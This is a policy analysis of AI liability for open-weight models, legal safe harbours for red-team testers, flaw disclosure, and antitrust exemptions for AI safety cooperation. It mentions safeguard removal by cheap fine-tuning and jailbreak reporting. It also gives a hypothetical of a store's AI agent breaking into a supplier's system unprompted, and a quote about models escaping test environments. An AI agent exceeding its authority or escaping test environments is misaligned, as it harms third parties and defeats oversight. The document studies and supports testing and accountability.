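Lawmakers could limit liability to foreseeable misuse, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophes does for open weights. But foreseeability alone excludes little. People have stripped the safeguards from thousands of open models, so any publisher can foresee that somebody will do it again. Unless courts also ask whether the publisher could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost, this rule would make publishers liable for nearly all misuse.

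Another option is to hold publishers responsible for what they knew and controlled. Or the law could release them altogether once somebody has substantially changed the model, and treat that person as the developer. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball defines anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, as the developer of the new version, so even a weekend's fine-tuning would qualify. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, lets officials decide what counts as a substantial modification, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

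The table applies these rules to the hospital attack and two other injuries. In one, volunteers fine-tune a medical model on faulty data, and it begins to leave allergies out of patients' notes. In the other, a clinic fine-tunes a model only to change its writing style, but the model already confused two drugs when it was published. The last row assumes that any fine-tuning counts as a substantial change.

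| Publisher answers for | Hospital attack | Error added by volunteers | Error in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | liable | liable | liable |
| foreseeable misuse and errors | liable | probably not liable | liable if it should have expected the error |
| what it knew and controlled | depends whether the test applies at release or at the attack | not liable | liable if it knew |
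| nothing after substantial change | not liable | not liable | not liable |

Under a rule based only on whether somebody changed the model, the publisher in the last column escapes responsibility for its own mistake because a clinic adjusted the model's prose. It would be better to base the rule on whether the change caused the injury.

More than one party can also be liable. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would let victims sue developers for negligence or under strict liability, for harms ranging from physical injury to damaged reputations. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft treats businesses that deploy a model as developers if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse it. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, they would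 be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either.

That matters a lot when one of them can't be found. Suppose a court values the hospital patient's injury at $1 million and finds the laboratory 20 per cent responsible and the stranger 80 per cent. If each is liable only for its own share, the patient receives $200,000 from the laboratory and nothing from the missing stranger. Under joint and several liability, the laboratory pays the whole $1 million and has a claim against the stranger for $800,000, which it can't collect unless the stranger is found. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophes also uses joint and several liability, but only among frontier developers, who are easier to find and more likely to be able to pay.

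In its product liability bill, the institute justifies putting the burden on developers by arguing that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm, because they have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms. This describes a closed model well, but a laboratory that publishes its weights may keep exclusive access only to its training data and test results. The argument therefore supports liability for what a publisher did before release better than liability for what happened afterwards.

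The Future of Life Institute also objects to contracts in which developers disclaim liability and shift it to their business customers. Open licences usually contain a disclaimer too. The disclaimer may defeat a claim by the clinic that downloaded the model, but the injured patient never agreed to it.

### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

In 2024 California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill from state senator Scott Wiener that set out a detailed division of responsibility. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test each model before release and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also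 have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The original developer's duties also covered fine-tuned versions of its model, unless the fine-tuner used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. If someone spent $50,000 on removing a model's refusals, the original developer still had to have taken reasonable care to guard against harm from that version. A company that spent $15 million and passed the compute threshold became the developer of a new model and took on the duties itself. Wiener added the $10 million figure in August 2024, which made clear that startups and hobbyists who adapted a large model would not become developers under the bill.

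The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the danger changes. Removing a model's refusals can take fewer than 100 examples, while a company might spend $15 million teaching it Indonesian without making it more dangerous. There is still a good reason to hold the original developer responsible for cheap modifications. If anyone can remove a safeguard for a few hundred dollars, the released model has a weakness that the developer can find by trying the same thing before publication. The case for shifting responsibility to whoever spends $10 million modifying the model is weaker, because a large fine-tuning run may not change a dangerous ability that the original developer built.

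Open-source developers and their allies objected strongly. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in August 2024 that no developer could predict every use of a model. She warned that the bill's shutdown requirement would deter people from building on open models, since somebody might switch off the software they depended on. By then the bill limited this requirement to copies in the developer's control, so it didn't cover downloaded weights.

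Her first objection was stronger, although the bill required developers only to take reasonable care against a short list of disasters, not to predict every use. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere, which was a simple test of marginal risk. But nobody had established what reasonable care meant for a model that strangers could retrain. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. If the computing cost was $100 million, the first penalty could reach $10 million. A cautious lawyer might well have advised a company to keep its weights private.

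AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that safety is a property of applications, not models, just as nobody can judge a blender's safety by examining its motor. The argument fits the clinic's note-taking software, where most of the danger depends on how doctors use it. It is less convincing for a model that can design a weapon, because the danger then comes from what the model itself can do.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later California enacted a different frontier safety law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had traded away liability provisions and weakened the law after lobbying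 by the technology industry. California therefore never tested SB 1047's division of responsibility in practice.

### The SAFE AI Act

On 2 December 2026, US Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act), which raises the same questions. Beyer's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, called it "the boldest, most comprehensive legislation to date" on safety requirements for frontier models.

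Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, also judge it the strongest of three serious frontier bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could also limit how fast companies increased their models' capabilities.

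The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, while most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, in a release announcing the sponsors' November outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Companies that broke the rules would pay civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger protections.

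None of the SAFE AI Act provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe bans the release of open weights. Opponents of SB 1047 often said that it would end such releases, and the same charge against the SAFE AI Act would have to rest on its effects. The bill concerns only frontier models, and it lets the Secretary block a model for being dangerous rather than for being open. Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before the release of any advanced model.

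But the power to block would probably restrict open models more than hosted ones. A Secretary with doubts about a hosted model can let the company release it and order a halt if something goes wrong. An emergency order would not reach copies of open weights on other people's computers, so the Secretary would have to settle those doubts before publication, and a careful official would refuse more often. If the safety standards required developers to keep monitoring their users, they would in effect ban open frontier models.

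The liability provision could be narrow or very broad, depending on whose intentions count. If a shop uses an open model as an agent to update stock records, and the agent breaks into a supplier's system without anyone telling it to, that is plainly an unintended action against a third party. Jacobs had such behaviour in mind when she complained in November of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In the hospital attack, by contrast, the model did what its user wanted, so the laboratory is not liable under this provision if the user's intention is what counts. But if the developer's intention counts, almost every misuse is unintended, and the laboratory is liable for nearly all of it.

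A court would also have to decide whether the stranger's retrained copy was still the laboratory's model. Ball's definition would make it the stranger's, while SB 1047's would have left it with the laboratory. In their summary of the SAFE AI Act, Hashim and colleagues mention no special treatment of open weights or modified copies. Judging by the provisions they report, the Act would not end open-weight release for models below the frontier. It could do so for the most capable models if its standards required control after release or its liability covered misuse of modified copies. The text is a discussion draft, so the sponsors could still rule out both.

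### The age-signal law

California has already had to adapt a duty designed for large companies to open-source projects, though in a law about children's online safety. AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, requires an operating system's provider to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup. The system must then give applications the user's age range. Apple and Microsoft can do this for iOS and Windows because each system has one identifiable provider and a standard process for creating accounts.

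Linux, by contrast, is a free operating system with many versions, some maintained by volunteers, and a version may have no central accounts. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that the law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to someone else's operating system or application. Open-source organisations, developers and users warned that small projects might have to stop serving people in California.

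Legislators responded with AB 1856, which clarifies that the duties apply to complete consumer applications and operating systems, not to their components. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach in its own law on age signals.

Slater considers this a good example of how to regulate open development. The age rules still apply to companies that have the accounts and infrastructure to carry them out, and volunteers do not have to rebuild their software around a duty meant for somebody else. He proposes that duties follow "an actor's actual knowledge and control", and does not think openness should exempt anyone from regulation. He notes that small projects got this result only because people with technical and legal expertise took part in the legislative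 process.

AB 1856 follows that principle only roughly, because its exemption depends on the licence. A company could sell laptops with an openly licensed operating system, run accounts for all its customers and still fall outside the duty, even though it has as much control as Microsoft. The same wording in an AI law would probably exempt Meta's Llama models, since their licence allows copying, redistribution and modification subject to conditions. Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition.

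A more important difference between age signals and model weights is that a publisher's safety work on a model has no substitute. If a volunteer's version of Linux sends no age signal, Apple and Microsoft still send theirs, so the law still works for most people. But the clinic and the hospital cannot filter the data that the laboratory has already used for training, and by the time they see the model, anyone else may have it too.

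### What knowledge and control leave out

The case for the knowledge-and-control rule is that it puts each duty on someone who can perform it. The clinic, unlike the laboratory, knows that doctors will rely on its notes. Requiring the laboratory to supervise every clinic would only discourage publication.

Liability is hard to decide when a publisher can foresee serious danger in general but knows nothing about the particular person who will cause it. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that control ends at publication. If courts judged control at the time of the injury, a publisher would almost never be liable for misuse, however reckless the release. But the laboratory had complete control until it chose to publish, so it makes sense to apply the test at the moment of release. Slater's rule allows this, because he objects to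 making developers monitor and control downstream uses, and he points out that open projects can test and document their work.

If liability depended on actual knowledge, a laboratory would also benefit from not looking for dangers, much as it could under the RISE Act's 30-day rule. Negligence law deals with this by judging developers on what a reasonable developer would have known. That standard could vary with a developer's resources, so that a frontier company would have to run expensive tests while four volunteers might only have to read the original model's documentation and try a few obvious attacks.

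A court would then ask which precautions were worth taking. American judges sometimes use a formula that Learned Hand, a federal judge, set out in 1947. Under it, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If the precaution would only reduce the probability of harm, B is compared with that reduction multiplied by L.

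Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a modified copy of a laboratory's model will cause $50 million of damage. Removing hacking material from the training data would cost $200,000 and cut the chance to 0.4 per cent. The filter would prevent 0.006 × $50 million, or $300,000, of expected harm, which is more than it costs, so the laboratory is negligent if it doesn't use it. But if half the attackers stopped by the filter switched to a rival's model and did the same damage, the filter would prevent only $150,000 of expected harm, and skipping it would not be negligent. The rival can make the same calculation, so neither filters its data, even though attackers could not switch in this way if both did. Courts handle this problem badly when they judge one publisher at a time. A legislature could avoid it by requiring the filter from every developer of a sufficiently capable model, but only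 within its own jurisdiction.

Sometimes a publisher learns of a danger after it has lost control of its model. A month after release, for example, a researcher might show the publisher that a cheap modification turns the model into an effective hacking tool. The publisher can't retrieve the copies, but it can stop distributing that version, warn the sites that host it and publish a safer one. These steps are within its power and cost little, so a knowledge-and-control rule could require them.

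Some victims would still go uncompensated, as they would under a safe harbour. If the laboratory tested its model properly, filtered the data and responded to the warning, the hospital patient could sue only the attacker and the anonymous stranger.

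## What legal protection do outside researchers need to test models?

In the last example, the publisher learned of the danger from a researcher. People who find such faults often have no contract with the developer, and some break its rules while looking for them. Another kind of safe harbour protects people who test models rather than those who publish them. Most versions rely on a company's promise rather than a statute.

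### What testers risk

Companies that host models usually forbid customers from using them to produce harmful material. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with fraud has to ask it to, which breaks the terms of service, and the company can then close the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without warning while the artist was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Lost subscription fees in such cases quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and a suspension can also interrupt academics' other projects if they need the same account for them.

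A company could also sue researchers for breach of contract if they break its terms of service. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, allows civil claims against people who use a computer without the owner's permission or beyond what it allows. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who only types questions into a chatbot. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI sought dismissal by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

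Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers who chose less sensitive topics or shared results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and it leaves out anyone who gave up on such research. It shows that some researchers are afraid, but not how much research their fear has prevented.

### The proposal for two safe harbours

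Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and waive any conflicting terms of service. Researchers also need a technical safe harbour, because a promise not to sue doesn't help them if they lose access to their accounts. Under this second commitment, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal and restore any account it had suspended by mistake.

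In return, testers would have to:

- test only the systems the company has listed;
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users;
- stop if they come across other people's private data, report it and delete their copies;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Several companies already had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security faults, such as a way into another customer's account. The proposal would also protect research into any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation. Companies would no longer make the final decision about whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision to their own "sole discretion", so a researcher who embarrassed them could not be sure of protection.

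No company can promise immunity from prosecution. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy was written for security research, and a later administration could withdraw it. Some images are illegal to generate whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments may have to legislate to allow tests that could produce such images.

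### Could attackers claim the protection?

The legal safe harbour would be little help to criminals who called themselves researchers, because a court would look at what they did. A fraudster would have to show that he had reported the flaw, kept it confidential and harmed nobody. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to report flaws, does not count extortion as good faith in its rules for security research. It tells researchers to ask first if they are unsure whether something is allowed.

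The technical safe harbour is riskier because the company has to decide whether to trust someone while the account is still usable. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 accounts for dangerous requests, 20 of which belong to researchers, and all 1,000 users appeal. If the reviewers recognise every researcher and wrongly believe only 5 per cent of the others, they restore the 20 researchers' accounts and 49 other accounts. The numbers are invented, and many users would not bother to appeal, but the example shows why a company can't just take users at their word.

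Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities and non-profits vet researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to them. This would greatly reduce the number of people posing as researchers. It would also make access harder for people without an institution, such as the artist who tested Midjourney, so companies would still need an appeals process for them. Companies could keep these users' accounts suspended until someone had checked their claim to be doing research, which would delay research but give an attacker no extra time.

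### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI was the first to act, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which protects testers only from the organisations that adopt it.

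By August 2026 the companies' practices still varied widely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a clear route for reporting ways around a model's safeguards. Both pay for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get permission to publish, with no time limit, which is much stricter than a 90-day delay. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity is unpaid but closer to the original proposal. Anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once the timing is agreed and warn other developers about the same flaw. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude reports of ways around safeguards from any disclosure programmes they have.

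Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies ignore reports partly because they fear liability, since a record that a company knew of a danger could help a victim prove negligence. Tying liability to actual knowledge would give companies more reason to ignore reports. Legislators could remove that incentive by treating a company as knowing about any credible report sent to it, whether or not anyone there read it.

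Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the field's independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbour into these evaluators' contracts, so that legal worries don't lead them to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. The protection would lapse if they went beyond the agreed scope. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, was mainly for researchers the company hasn't chosen.

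Politicians have mostly offered encouragement. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, supported a safe harbour and compared it to the protection that cybersecurity testers already have.

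### The copyright exemption

Security researchers have one protection in federal regulations. Section 1201 can make it illegal to bypass a software lock even on a device the researcher owns, so every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Librarian first granted one for good-faith security research in 2015. It applies to lawfully acquired devices, and to other computers if their owner or operator agrees. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and its results must mainly serve security or safety. In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, so the security exemption should continue until October 2030.

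In the previous round, a petitioner asked for a similar exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, a group of academics and others wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, also supported an AI exemption. Trade groups for app makers and the entertainment industry objected that the request was too broad.

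Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the research is valuable and would probably be fair use. But supporters had to show that section 1201 was preventing the research, and Perlmutter concluded that the obstacle was the companies' control over their own services. An exemption would not stop OpenAI from closing a researcher's account. She quoted Longpre and colleagues' own statement that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

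She also doubted that the researchers were violating section 1201. Most federal trial courts that had considered the question had ruled that logging in with a valid password does not count as bypassing a lock, even if the user then breaks the terms of service. Supporters had also not shown that usage limits or a model's safeguards control access to a copyrighted work.

The refusal partly reassures testers, because the office responsible for the exemptions thinks they probably don't need one for ordinary testing. But a court could disagree, and Perlmutter relied on the evidence in front of her. Her reasoning also doesn't protect testers from claims for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. She suggested Congress might wish to act and invited researchers to return with better evidence. Proposals for the next round were due by 24 August 2026, and supporters' evidence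 is due on 7 December.

### Testing a downloaded model

Most of these difficulties arise when researchers test models on somebody else's computer. Longpre and colleagues found that independent testers concentrated on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and that Llama was popular because researchers could run it themselves without risking an account. The U.S. Copyright Office likewise noted that supporters of the exemption had cited research on open models, but no instance in which anything had obstructed it.

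| Risk or problem | Model on the company's servers | Model on the tester's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Losing access | company can close the account | no account to close |
| Breach of contract | terms of service | licence |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | possible claim | no company computer involved |
| Section 1201 | unlikely to apply to ordinary testing | no harm to research shown in 2024 |
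| Illegal content | criminal law applies | criminal law applies |
| Repairing a flaw | company updates its own copy | old copies stay as they are |

Downloading a model also has scientific advantages. The model doesn't change during an experiment, and researchers can examine its internal workings, which companies rarely allow. However, testing a downloaded model doesn't show how a product behaves with a company's own filters. If researchers rent a server or use a hosting service, the provider's terms and the hacking law apply again.

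Licences can still restrict what testers do. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ends a user's rights if the user brings an intellectual property claim over the model or its outputs, so an artist who found copied work and sued would lose permission to keep testing. Meta also reserved the right to revoke access if it decided that a researcher was not acting in good faith. It could not delete the researcher's copy, but a university's lawyers might tell the researcher to stop using it. Publishers of open models could solve this by adding a sentence to the licence that permits good-faith testing and publication of the results. This would barely help attackers, who already have the weights and are unlikely to worry about the licence.

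### Reporting flaws in open models

A tester who finds a flaw in an open model may not know whom to tell, because the flaw could affect the original publisher, the site that hosts the weights and hundreds of downstream developers. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard report that describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it occurs. A new coordination centre would pass the report to everyone affected and decide when to tell the public. Longpre and Appel also recommend legal protection for testers and payments for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

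In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three let people report anonymously, which matters to anyone afraid of being sued. Eight shared reports with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. The researchers consulted 49 experts and built a tool that prepares one report for many recipients. When it launched in July, the tool was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). It does not accept child sexual abuse material and directs people who find it to the authorities.

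The 90-day delay is meant to give a company time to fix a flaw before the details become public. But even if the report reaches the right people and they fix the flaw, old copies of an open model will still have it when the delay ends. For the most dangerous flaws, it would be safer to publish a warning and permanently leave out the instructions for exploiting them.

For less dangerous flaws, better documentation may be enough. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, organisers invited participants to find flaws in OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2025) describes how a panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports. The panel paid participants who showed that the public needed a clearer account of the model's purpose, capabilities and dangers, and it decided how to change the documentation.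 Small projects could copy this approach if someone had time to read the reports, but volunteers may not, and a safe harbour for testers does not pay them to do it.

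## Could AI companies earn antitrust protection by releasing open models?

A flaw that testers find in one company's model may also affect its rivals' models. The companies could warn each other, test each other's systems, or agree to hold back a dangerous capability until they had safeguards for it. But agreements between competitors can draw scrutiny under American antitrust law, and AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York, wants the companies to publish model weights in exchange for that protection.

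### Why rivals hesitate to cooperate

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says that an agreement to delay new models might be illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Safety might not excuse the agreement even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lose such cases pay treble damages, so a delay that cost subscribers $100 million could cost the companies $300 million.

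Sharing information is less risky, but lawyers are cautious about that too. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but mainly ones already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have feared scrutiny if they shared unreleased ones. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites this testimony in arguing for a bill that its writers advised on, though they concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

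In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one. The suit may fail because a company that slows down on its own has not made an agreement, but the companies still have to pay to defend against it.

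### The Latta amendment

In June 2026 Bob Latta, a Republican representative from Ohio, proposed an antitrust exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have let companies exchange information and assistance, including software, data and staff, to deal with listed security risks and to coordinate delays or limits on developing or releasing AI. Before any such delay or limit, companies would have had to tell the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in writing which risk they were addressing and what they would restrict.

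The listed risks were:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down;
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these dangers;
- theft or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that threatens national security;
- unauthorised access, including distillation, that creates a serious danger or benefits one of those countries.

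A company had to act in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose, which meant that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the use could serve any other purpose. Anyone receiving information also needed internal controls to limit other uses. Two companies could have exchanged lists of fraudulent accounts, for example, but would have lost protection if their sales teams had used the lists to find each other's best customers. The exemption was an affirmative defence, so the company had to prove that these conditions were met.

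The amendment stated that information sharing could not extend to price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but this limit didn't apply to coordinated delays. Companies that agreed on a delay would have had to rely on proving their purpose. They would also have lost the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC decided that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

The House Rules Committee allowed votes on more than 300 amendments to the defence bill, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. Latta's amendment was apparently not one of them, since the alphabetical part of the committee's list goes straight from Langworthy to Lee. On 23 July he introduced a separate bill with eight cosponsors from both parties, and the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the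 same proposal in the Senate that day.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect agreements to delay, whereas the amendment mentioned only exchanges of information and assistance for that purpose. Companies would notify the Justice Department but not the FTC. Officials could no longer remove the exemption simply by deciding that the companies had behaved unreasonably, but they could still ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their purpose or if the cooperation was likely to increase overall security risk.

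Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Gold reported in September that senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Latta's separate bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Neither the amendment nor the bill calls for companies to publish model weights.

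Critics doubt that the companies' motive is safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request for an exemption as "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration was also hostile. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

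Just Security replies that guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers, or stop claims under state law. In 2014 the agencies issued guidance that companies could share information about cyber threats, but Congress still passed an exemption the following year.

### The Manhattan Institute's trade

In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed adding a condition to the protection. Their brief, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, would work as follows:

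1. Congress creates a safe harbour for companies that cooperate on safety and against theft and distillation.
2. A company that claims it commits to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
3. Independent evaluators assess the risks of each version.
4. The company publishes the weights of each version that passes.

They argue that developers choose Chinese open models partly because American releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around. The leading American companies keep even their older models closed, in part because they fear distillation. If these companies received antitrust protection in exchange for releasing their older models, they could work together to defend their newest ones while everyone else built on the older ones.

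The proposal's summary does not specify how capable the open versions must be, how soon after the closed ones they must be released, who would evaluate them, or what happens if a version fails. Those terms largely determine whether the trade is worth making.

### What a company would give up

The Manhattan Institute expects open releases to make AI cheaper because any company with servers can offer a published model. Suppose a developer charges $10 for an amount of text that costs $3 to process. Once the developer publishes the weights, other hosts can offer the same model for less, until competition brings the price close to $3.

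The hospital's saving comes out of the developer's profit. If the developer earns $700 million a year from the model and releasing it would halve that, it will claim the safe harbour only if the protection is worth more than $350 million a year to it. Much of the value of safety cooperation goes to other people, so the developer may refuse even when cooperating would benefit society by far more than that. A company that already publishes its models would give up almost nothing by claiming the safe harbour.

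A joint delay could also fail if one company refused to take part. Just Security points out that if several American companies have comparable models, a Chinese developer may need access to only one of them to distil its capabilities.

### How late is too late?

A company could keep most of its profit by publishing only models that no longer sell. In mid-2026 the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. The table uses that gap to estimate how useful a scheduled release would be, assuming the open version is as good as the closed one.

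| Delay after the closed launch | Position against the best rival open model |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 to 4 months ahead |
| 6 months | from 1 month ahead to 2 months behind |
| 12 months | 5 to 8 months behind |

Safety, however, favours a longer delay. A model released after 12 months would add little risk, because people could already download a better one. After three months, it might give attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere, and evaluators would have had less time to understand it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly distinguishes the increasingly well-understood risks of models behind the frontier from the unfamiliar risks of frontier models.

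The proposers can answer that an older American model would still appeal to customers who distrust Chinese ones, and that a reliable schedule has value even if each model is slightly behind. This is plausible for a hospital with strict security rules, but less so for a startup choosing on price and quality. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes GLM 5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used after its breach, as within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. To prevent companies from releasing weak models just to qualify, Congress could require each version to match the best open model on the day of release. That would make the schedule useful, but some versions would carry more risk.

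### When a model fails its evaluation

The proposers rely on independent evaluation to prevent dangerous releases, which is better than leaving the decision to a company that will lose its safe harbour if it doesn't publish. But evaluators make mistakes, and release is permanent. If five companies each released two models a year, and each evaluation had a 2 per cent chance of passing a model that should have failed, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year would be about 18 per cent. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to finish on time.

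Deciding whether a company should keep its protection after a model fails its evaluation is harder. If the company keeps it, it has a reason to let its models fail, because it could skip the work of making an open version safe, keep the weights private and go on cooperating with its rivals. If the company loses it, it has a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. It would also lose the right to share information about a dangerous model when its rivals most needed a warning.

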